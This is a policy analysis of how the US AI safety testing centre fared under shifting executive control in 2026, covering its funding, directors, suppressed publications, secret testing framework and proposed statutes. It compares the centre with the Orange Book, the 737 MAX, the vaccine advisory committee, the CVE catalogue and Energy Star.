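Biden's order required developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industry's part in national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but had not finished it when Trump took office. He revoked the order on his first day, and the duty to report lost its basis. Because no rule was in place, the administration did not have to publish an explanation, and no company could demand one as State Farm had.

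The AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it to help carry out the order, so the department could decide its future. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, chose to keep it.

According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Trump's own order, issued in early June 2026, asked developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of a classified process for deciding which models the order covered and assessing them, and of setting up an AI and cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

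The administration was just as changeable in June, when it used stronger powers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that the company had to withdraw both models from the public. By the end of the month the department had lifted the controls completely, but it reserved the right to reconsider. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. Because there was no published threshold, other developers could not tell whether their own models might be next.

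### Money

Reports of the centre's budget differ. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and the British institute's at almost six times as much.

Both figures are right. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for CAISI, which also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. Half the loan plus the appropriation makes $15 million. The British comparisons fit too, because eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both put the British budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

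Only the $10 million appropriation recurs, so the centre's funding will return to that level when the loan runs out, unless something replaces it. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to the centre's future.

Congress also allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, when Biden was president. The regular budget therefore stayed about the same after the change of government, probably because Congress sets it. But the centre has to test far more capable models with the same money. According to the Associated Press, there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the AP that checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. Checking every step takes more work, which is harder to afford on a flat budget.

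### Staff

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A government could reasonably object to someone from Anthropic judging Anthropic's models. But Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July, so having worked for a large developer did not rule people out in general.

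The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since also been acting director. The centre therefore had three people in charge in about four months, while developers were deciding how much access to unreleased models to give it.

The White House could change the centre's direction without dismissing the technical staff, because the director decides what to test first and whether to object when an official asks to keep a report private. A director who expects to last a few months, or who also runs another agency, is in a weak position to object.

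### Name and scope

The centre's name lost the word "safety" in June 2025 and had also lost "AI" by November 2026, after Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cites a poll in which 53 per cent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence". The new name may therefore make the centre harder for the public to recognise.

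The changes in scope matter more. Under Lutnick the centre became the main point of contact for companies that want the government to test commercial AI systems or work with them on research and good practice. CAISI says its May agreements concerned national security, and they allow testing in classified settings. But in June the White House published a national security memorandum whose section on AI threats named security officials and left out CAISI, the Journal reported. Giving the work to other agencies shrank the centre's role without anyone having to amend its remit.

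The government has also tried to change the content of NIST's guidance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. A law Congress passed at the end of 2020 required NIST to write the framework and update it periodically. The White House therefore can't abolish the framework by executive order, but the law leaves the wording to NIST, whose leaders answer to the president through the commerce secretary.

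People can disagree about whether diversity belongs in a guide to managing AI risk. Rehnquist's argument applies here, since voters had just elected a president who thought it didn't. A critic would reply that a technical framework becomes less useful abroad, and to the next government, if each administration deletes the previous one's concerns from it.

### Publication

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration put the new executive order into effect. White House officials also had the centre take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, according to the Journal. Transformer found no public explanation for the removal.

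In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House had finished its testing framework by early August, so if the halt was meant to last only until then, it has lasted longer than intended, though other parts of the order may have taken more time.

The government can stop publication with almost no effort, but doing so removes most of the centre's value to outsiders. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Car buyers can use published crash results even if no rule changes. A confidential AI test result can influence only the officials and developers who see it.

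Outsiders cannot now tell whether CAISI is doing good work. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, it may have reported its findings privately, or the companies may have chosen to leave them out.

### The testing framework nobody can read

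On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the document.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued within weeks. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the suit from the plaintiff's side. By mid-September the group had narrowed its request to four things:

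- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse set up after the June order;
- the identity of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models;
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post based on the government's letter, counts 30 records totalling 60 pages. The government's index lists the framework as *Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models*, dated 31 July and seven pages long.

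The government relied on exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and internal government discussions to withhold the framework. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian news article, reported in September that the framework itself was not classified and that only parts of the process were, chiefly the benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. If so, the exemption for classified information seems unlikely to cover the whole document, though part of it may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. The exemption for internal discussions also suits a draft better than a framework that the White House has announced as finished.

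Before the refusal, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that the government would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*. The government has a good case for hiding the benchmarks, as other evaluators hide their test questions. The case is much weaker for hiding the legal authority, the list of partners and the terms of participation, because publishing them would not help an attacker.

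Protect Democracy worries mainly that officials who decide in private which models to approve, and who gets early access, could speed up approvals for companies the White House likes. No evidence has emerged that they have done so. But according to TecnoAndroid, a judge has ruled that Trump acted unlawfully in blacklisting Anthropic, so the concern has some basis.

Secrecy also makes the framework unusually easy to undo. The next president could replace it without announcing anything, and nobody outside would know what had changed. Even a successor who wanted to keep it would find it hard to show that companies had followed it.

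### The White House Accord

The one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is at least public. Crowell & Moring describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to supervise them all. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

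For two months the administration did not say how it would check what the companies did. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set the first dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

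The auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. Because the standards are internal, each company can apparently set its own, so an auditor could pass six companies under six different standards. The Accord also commits the companies to meeting regularly to establish standards, which might lead to a common one. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

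Dates and outside auditors still make the Accord easier to check than the pledges companies gave the Biden White House in 2023, which had neither. The Accord imposes no legal duty for a later president to repeal, but a company that has hired an auditor and set up a board committee will have contracts in place, and staff and directors with a reason to continue. If companies do only the minimum, little will remain when the White House stops asking.

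The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October, is responsible for following up the Accord. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority, so a later president could disband it as easily as Trump created it. One of its four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law and is investigating several large AI companies. Ferguson could therefore pursue a company for breaking its promises, but he also helps to lead a body whose stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI.

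### What came through

Some of CAISI's capacity survived both the change of government and the turmoil of 2026. The Journal and Transformer both reported that it kept testing models internally after it stopped publishing. In July, Transformer still described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but by November the Associated Press was reporting departures.

The testing agreements also survived. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones under Biden, and the centre renegotiated them and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements last only as long as both sides want them, but the companies seem to want them to continue. OpenAI has argued, both publicly and in private with officials, for giving the centre more money and responsibility.

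This support is good evidence that the centre is useful to developers, but weaker evidence that it is independent of them. Developers may support the centre because its testers are a small, familiar group that cannot block a release, whereas security agencies might. AI analysts told the Journal that companies could face delays if national security officials judged their models risky.

State laws also continued to use NIST's framework, because a president cannot amend a state statute. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company may have a defence if it has substantially followed NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. However, the law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so a federal rewrite would apply in Texas too. Congress could also override state laws directly. A House discussion draft released in June would suspend some of them for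 three years.

### Whether the centre should be closer to the White House

The decision about Mythos in June is the best argument for moving the centre closer to the White House. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence. The outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the centre's staff reported to the White House, their findings might reach the people making the decision. A more prominent centre could also get more money. A testing body can be close to power and still have its findings published. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute's findings still appear in developers' published documents.

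Critics respond that the centre moved closer to the White House in the same year it lost the freedom to publish. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A centre that works mainly for security officials would have less reason to test for discrimination or fraud.

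Closeness would also expose the centre to people who want less testing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on technology, has warned that an overzealous process, whoever runs it, could slow the release of models.

It is too early to know whether closeness to the White House will bring funding, because Congress sets budgets a year at a time and the reporting arrangement only became public in November. The arrangement's informality is already a problem, because without written terms Congress cannot see whether the White House may edit findings or only read them.

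### State authority and unlegislated authority

The American record could show that a safety standard should not depend on a government at all, or only that it should not depend on an official's discretion.

The second explanation fits most of the evidence. Congress had set the centre's regular budget and ordered NIST to produce a risk framework, and both survived the change of government. Officials changed the executive order, the directors, the centre's name and its publications, all of which they could do on their own authority. Even the secret framework partly supports this explanation, because the administration had to list what it was withholding under a statute, the Freedom of Information Act. Without that list, the public would not know the document's title or length.

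A statute does not guarantee stability. The export control statute gives the Commerce Department so much discretion that it imposed controls on Anthropic and withdrew them within a month. Congress can also weaken a standard, as it did when it removed the fuel-economy fines. A statute protects a standard best when it creates a specific duty that somebody can enforce in court, as State Farm did when it sued over air bags. Nobody can sue CAISI for not publishing an evaluation, because no law requires it to publish one. Bills in Congress would put CAISI into law, but a bill that only established it would not make its director harder to remove or its reports harder to suppress.

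The British institute also has no regulatory powers, yet it kept its testing and much of its influence through a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of name in 2025. So a standard-setter without legislation behind it can last if successive governments want it to. The American centre had the same weak legal position, but its government was divided over who should test AI models and who should see the results.

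Legislation also has a drawback, because whatever makes a rule hard to weaken also makes it hard to update, as with OSHA's chemical limits. Congress would therefore do better to require testing and a published summary than to write particular AI tests into law. Officials who wanted to suppress a result would then have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.

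## When a government standard-setter loses credit or money

CAISI's troubles are too recent to show what users do when the government body behind a standard falters, but other American cases offer more evidence. US government standards for secure computers, aircraft, vaccination, software flaws and household appliances have each lost money, credibility or political support at some point, and the people who relied on them had to rescue, replace or work around the existing arrangement.

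### Secure computers: the Orange Book

In August 1983 a computer security centre inside the NSA published criteria for judging commercial operating systems. Engineers called them the Orange Book, after the cover. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, writes partly as an insider, since he had commented on the drafts and three decades later was one of the seven experts who examined NIST's cryptography.

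Vendors submitted their products, and the centre's evaluators graded them from D, the lowest, to A1. At C2, users decide who may open their files, and the system records what people do. From B1 upwards, the system also labels files by classification and stops secret material from reaching anyone without clearance, even if the file's owner wants to share it.

The centre expected vendors to pass C2 quickly and then seek higher ratings, because customers would want the stronger controls, but customers mostly didn't. Commercial customers had no use for classification labels, and in a Navy experiment, an email system built on the same principles proved almost unusable. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation that year for lack of buyers.

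Vendors also found it harder than they had hoped to predict how evaluators would apply the text. A draft had listed IBM's RACF as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file was free of data from deleted ones. Evaluators later demanded design documents that the book hardly required at the lower grades. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which satisfied the evaluators but did not help the engineers. A 1988 forum post defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

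The government could still create demand at the bottom of the scale. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The centre finished no more than four evaluations in any year before 1992, but it finished 17 in 1994, including some for new versions of products it had already passed.

The Orange Book ended because of a rule that the centre would evaluate only American vendors' products. Other governments set up their own schemes, and many of them settled on a shared set of European criteria. A company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations. Talks on a joint scheme began in the early 1990s, and in 1999 the Common Criteria replaced both sets of criteria. When Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out evaluations under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results.

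Users got one evaluation instead of two, but the successor kept the old method. For several years evaluators kept asking for design documents, while independent researchers showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American body that had taken over from the centre concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost.

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good because it sent researchers and vendors down blind alleys. He gives it some credit for making basic access controls common, though he thinks vendors might have added them anyway. The centre's own people have doubts too. The book's grades applied to standalone computers, as Schaefer acknowledges in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, but offices began connecting their computers to each other in the 1980s.

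### Aircraft after the 737 MAX crashes

When a regulator certifies a new aircraft, its foreign counterparts usually accept most of its findings and check a few points themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did the main certification work for Boeing's aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight software acting on data from a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

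The second crash was on 10 March. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. The European regulator then told the FAA that it would not delegate its review of Boeing's changes.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
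| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

Europe took ten weeks longer than the United States to clear the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again, and added some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, but China and the United States were in a trade dispute for much of that time, so safety may not explain the whole delay.

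Airlines fared badly because they had paid for aircraft they could not fly and had no other regulator to turn to. Passengers did better because their regulators had legal powers and their own engineers, and needed only a day or two to act.

Foreign regulators lost confidence in the FAA's judgment of whether an aircraft met the written standards, but nobody abandoned the standards themselves. American and European airworthiness rules were already very similar and stayed so. Foreign regulators also kept their agreements with the FAA and still accept much of its work, though European officials said they would examine Boeing's next aircraft more closely. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of the company employees who do certification work.

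### Vaccines after the advisers' dismissal

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines and when. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, citing their financial ties to drug companies, and appointed his own.

The committee's critics thought this was overdue. Siri, a lawyer on Kennedy's side of the debate, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old committee's members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

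On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the new appointments, the new committee's votes and the changes to the childhood schedule. He found that some of the new members lacked the vaccine expertise the law required. According to Siri, Murphy also found that the CDC should have consulted the committee before changing the schedule.

The committee last met in December 2025, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026), a newsletter from Children's Health Defense. Kennedy used to lead that group, which is trying to join the case, so its dates are more reliable than its opinions. An appeals court heard the government's case in October but did not rule that day. The government has appealed only over the appointments, so on Siri's reading the old childhood schedule could stay in force even if the government wins.

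UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, relaying The Guardian, reports that experts have pointed out Kennedy could appoint a new committee at any time by following the proper procedure. His department has since asked for nominations. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump meanwhile signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, so parents looking for the federal position could find two different ones.

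Substitutes appeared within about three months of the dismissals. The academy had given its own vaccine advice since the 1930s and had coordinated it with the CDC's since the 1990s, so it only had to stop coordinating to offer an alternative. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of north-eastern states did much the same. The insurers' main trade association promised that its members would cover everything the old committee had recommended until the end of 2026.

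Groups that write rival standards have conflicts of interest too. The academy receives money from several vaccine makers, including Pfizer and Merck (tdefender, *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*). This funding does not make the academy's schedule wrong, but Kennedy made the same kind of complaint about the people he dismissed.

The substitutes could not take over the committee's legal role. Health insurers must cover a vaccine only after the committee recommends it, and in some states pharmacists can't give it without that recommendation. UA.News reports on an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna that the drug regulator approved in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over. A 63-year-old man with asthma, whose doctor had advised him to get it, found one pharmacy nearby that stocked it and had to pay $40. His insurer explained that the committee had not recommended the vaccine.

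The delay can last much longer than the dispute. Insurers must cover a vaccine from the first insurance year that starts at least twelve months after the committee recommends it. If the committee recommends the Moderna vaccine in 2027, most insurers will not have to cover it until January 2029.

People who wanted older vaccines noticed much less. Insurers still seem to be covering products that protect against respiratory syncytial virus, even though the judge's order suspended the recommendation for them.

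Trust in the CDC has also fallen. KFF, a health research organisation, found in autumn 2025 that about half of Americans trusted the agency for vaccine information, down from more than 60 per cent two years earlier. The new committee is only one possible cause, since Kennedy's department also forced out the CDC's director that August. The legal scholar Dorit Reiss told The Guardian that the dispute had badly damaged confidence in the committee's independence, and that the committee might never work as it used to.

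### Software flaws and the CVE catalogue

Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly known software flaw a number, so that security staff know they are discussing the same bug. Hundreds of companies and other bodies assign the numbers, and scanners, suppliers and governments all use them. MITRE, a non-profit company, runs the programme under a contract with the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

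On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment, and the numbering of vulnerabilities continued without interruption. CISA later said the problem was contract administration, not funding.

Even so, by the end of that month some board members had announced a non-profit foundation that could run the programme without depending on one government, and Luxembourg's computer emergency centre had launched a decentralised numbering scheme. In May the EU opened a vulnerability database that it had already planned, which also uses CVE numbers. Most users stayed with CVE, because scanners built to read CVE numbers must be rewritten before they can work with another system.

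The programme outlasted the extension, but it now has far more work. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that submissions to the US vulnerability database more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, and were a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. By 18 September the programme had published more than 67,000 flaws for the year. AI is one cause of the increase, and SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the models that have sped up the discovery of flaws.

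In September CISA published a plan for improving the catalogue, which it called an "essential public good". The proposed measures of progress include how quickly the programme makes decisions, how many conflicts of interest it resolves and how far outsiders trust it, but the plan sets no targets or deadlines. Sceptical experts complained that CISA had not published baseline figures for measuring progress or dealt with how records identify the affected software, Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. The official in charge of CISA's response to vulnerabilities announced in October that she was leaving, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

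The near-lapse also persuaded some members of Congress to try to put the arrangement into law. A planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would do this, according to DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026). Officials have warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, according to his *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). These officials have an interest in keeping their discretion, but OSHA's chemical limits suggest that their concern is reasonable.

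An amendment that named only CISA would leave the CVE catalogue with a single sponsor. Security specialists had already criticised it as a "single point of failure", according to IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026).

### The Energy Star label

Manufacturers can choose to put the Energy Star label on products such as refrigerators and boilers that meet energy-efficiency criteria set by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The label dates from 1992. Scientific American's *Shuttering of EPA's Energy Star Program Would Affect Electric Bills* cites a 2022 survey in which 89 per cent of American households recognised it.

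On 5 May 2025, EPA managers showed staff a reorganisation chart that marked the Energy Star programme for closure. Donald Trump had also tried to close it in his first term but gave up after manufacturers and lawmakers of both parties objected, according to CBS News' *Trump administration plans to eliminate the Energy Star program after 3 decades*.

The companies that use the label had begun defending it before the chart appeared. In March, large trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to the EPA, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). More than 1,000 companies, cities and organisations followed in April (Marshall, 2025, *1,000 companies, cities urge EPA to save Energy Star*). In June, 33 trade groups wrote to Congress.

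The trade groups' letter, *U.S. Consumer Products, Manufacturing, Real Estate, and Retail Sectors Strongly Support* (2025), opposes a private replacement, which could "significantly alter and overly complicate the program". A footnote lists some of the federal laws that refer to Energy Star, including a tax credit for builders of certified homes and rules on what the government buys. A private label could easily copy the technical criteria, but Congress would have to amend those laws, and the label would take years to become as well known.

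ENERGY STAR's free software for measuring energy use covers nearly a quarter of US commercial floor space, according to *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* (Reott, 2026), written for the Alliance to Save Energy, which campaigns for the programme. BOMA, the building owners' association, says its members use the software every day, partly to meet local requirements. If the EPA had switched it off, those owners would have needed another way to meet them.

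The EPA never announced a change of plan. But *EPA Retreats From Plans To End The Energy Star Program* (Joselow and Friedman, 2025) reports, based on federal records, that soon after the May announcement the agency renewed four contracts with the consulting firm that helps run Energy Star, one of them until September 2030. Congress then gave the programme at least $33,024,000 for 2026.

In March 2026 the EPA agreed to hand leadership of the programme to the Energy Department. It did not need Congress's approval, because the 2005 law that established the programme names both agencies and lets them divide the work by agreement. The law protected the label without protecting the staff who knew how to run it.

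EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) runs for ten years, but it is not binding, and either agency can leave with a year's notice. The agencies gave themselves 90 days to write a transition plan and took nearly twice that. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026), they released the plan on 28 August and expect to finish the move by July 2027. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm, noted in *DOE's Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* that nobody had explained whether or how the EPA's $33 million would follow the programme. The agreement does allow the EPA to transfer funds.

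Shoppers have probably noticed little change. Michigan Public reported in February that products already approved were still in shops, but an advocate for the programme said staff losses had slowed the certification of new ones.

### What the cases have in common

The table lists the conditions that seem most likely to have mattered. The entries are judgments, and a reader could reasonably disagree with a few of them.

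| Case | Was a substitute ready? | What had users already invested? | Could professionals judge quality for themselves? | Did the law name the old body? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Yes, the European criteria | Some: evaluations and paperwork | Yes, by attacking the products | No, only a purchasing policy | An international scheme replaced it |
| 737 MAX | Yes, other regulators | A great deal: aircraft and training | Only regulators with their own engineers | Yes, but other countries' laws named their own regulators | Others rely on the FAA less |
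| Vaccines | Yes for advice, no for legal effect | Some: insurance and pharmacy rules | Yes, from published trials | Yes | Rival schedules, and delays for new vaccines |
| CVE | No | A great deal: tools that read the numbers | Yes | No | The same operator and sponsor continue |
| Energy Star | No | A great deal: products, software, local rules | Partly, with laboratory tests | Yes, two agencies | The label continues under the other agency |

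Users moved some of their reliance elsewhere in the three cases where a substitute was ready, and kept the old standard in the two where none was. The availability of substitutes may explain this pattern, but whether a substitute exists can also depend on how well the old standard suits its users. Appliance makers had no substitute partly because they liked the existing label and lobbied against a private one. European governments developed their own security criteria because the Americans would not evaluate European products.

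A substitute also appears faster when an established body can provide it. Foreign aviation regulators and the pediatricians' academy acted quickly because they already had staff, experience and a reputation. Governments had to negotiate the Common Criteria from rival texts, which took most of a decade.

Users stayed loyal to standards they had already spent money on, and that spending also led Energy Star's users to lobby for it. But past spending does not make a standard good, and users of the CVE catalogue, like the companies that had installed DES, would find it hard to leave even if its records got worse.

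Whether people accepted a replacement depended most on professional judgment. Doctors could compare the academy's schedule with published trials and decide for themselves. Airlines and passengers could not inspect flight software, so they needed another regulator with the power to demand it. The Orange Book's evaluators were also professionals, but outsiders showed that their grades were poor predictors of which products would resist attack.

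Naming a body in law helped in one case and hurt in another. It helped Energy Star, because officials could not easily abolish a programme that Congress had established and funded, though the programme's supporters were also unusually well organised and may have mattered more than the law. It hurt people who wanted a new vaccine, because their insurers' duty to cover it depended on a committee that could not meet. The CVE catalogue survived without such legal protection because CISA found a way to extend the contract overnight.

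Five chosen cases can't establish any of this firmly. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and five cases can cover at most five of those. The CVE catalogue and Energy Star both lacked a substitute and had heavily invested users, so it is unclear which of the two explains the result. All five cases are American. They are also well known, probably because they involved unusually important standards or unusually loud defenders. A standard that lost its funding and quietly disappeared would not be on the list. The vaccine, CVE and Energy Star cases are also unfinished, and an appeals court, a defence bill or next year's budget could change their results.

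AI safety tests don't match any row of the table. The British AI Security Institute is a partial substitute for the American centre, as foreign regulators were for the FAA, but it can't order a model out of use. Developers have invested little in any one government's tests, so they could easily abandon them. Few professionals outside the laboratories can check the results, and US law mostly does not name the body that produces them.

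The damage would also come sooner with AI. Vaccines and refrigerators approved before the trouble were largely unaffected, while new ones had to wait. A refrigerator certified in 2024 is still the same in 2026, but AI developers replace their best models within months. If a testing body stalled for a year, it might have no results for any of the models people were using.

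## Proposals to make AI standards less dependent on one government

People who rely on an AI safety test have few alternatives if the body that runs it loses its funding or credibility. Lawmakers, scholars and companies have proposed remedies that include writing the American testing centre into law and leaving much of the work to private auditors, foreign governments or insurers.

### The American centre in statute

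The Commerce Department created the centre, so the department can give it new duties or abolish it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would be its fourth name in about three years, and the first that a commerce secretary couldn't change.

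The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would decide actual spending separately. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that kept the committee from authorising more than $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of top technical experts the centre could hire.

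A statute would protect the centre from abolition better than from interference, because naming the centre in law would not stop a president from borrowing its staff. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

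Congress could also give the director a fixed term, but the courts might not uphold it. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, despite Congress's attempt to prevent this. The ruling may not apply to the AI centre, which does not regulate companies as the bureau does. A legal duty to publish test results would avoid the constitutional problem because it would not limit whom the president may dismiss.

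The bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers would take it out of the Commerce Department, since a department that exists to promote economic growth may not welcome warnings about a leading industry's products. They have considered the departments of Energy, State and War. The Energy Department already has supercomputers and national security experience. A security department might well fund the centre better, but it would have even less reason than Commerce to publish the centre's findings.

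### The FRONTIER Act and the elections

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed putting the centre into law as part of a 269-page discussion draft. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years. Because the draft was so long and might have had to go through eight committees, it was split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

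They put the safety rules for developers in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make several of the year's upheavals harder to repeat:

- The Commerce Department would have to make its rules through public notice and comment. A later administration would have to repeal them the same way and could have to defend its reasons in court, as the Reagan administration did over air bags.
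- Developers would have to publish redacted copies of outside assessments themselves. Officials could not stop publication just by giving an instruction to an agency.
- State attorneys general could ask to receive the assessments and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, even if federal prosecutors took no interest. One violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

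The Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to give the factual basis for a final order in writing, describe any corrective action that would remove the risk, and state the criteria for lifting the order. Anthropic's competitors lacked this kind of guidance in June 2026. The bill would help them less than it could, because the secretary would have to apply methods for judging such a risk, and attach the results, only if the Commerce Department had published them.

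The bill gives considerable discretion to an under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The under secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers, but the same provision gives no power to lower them. If smaller models became dangerous as methods improved, Congress would have to lower the thresholds itself.

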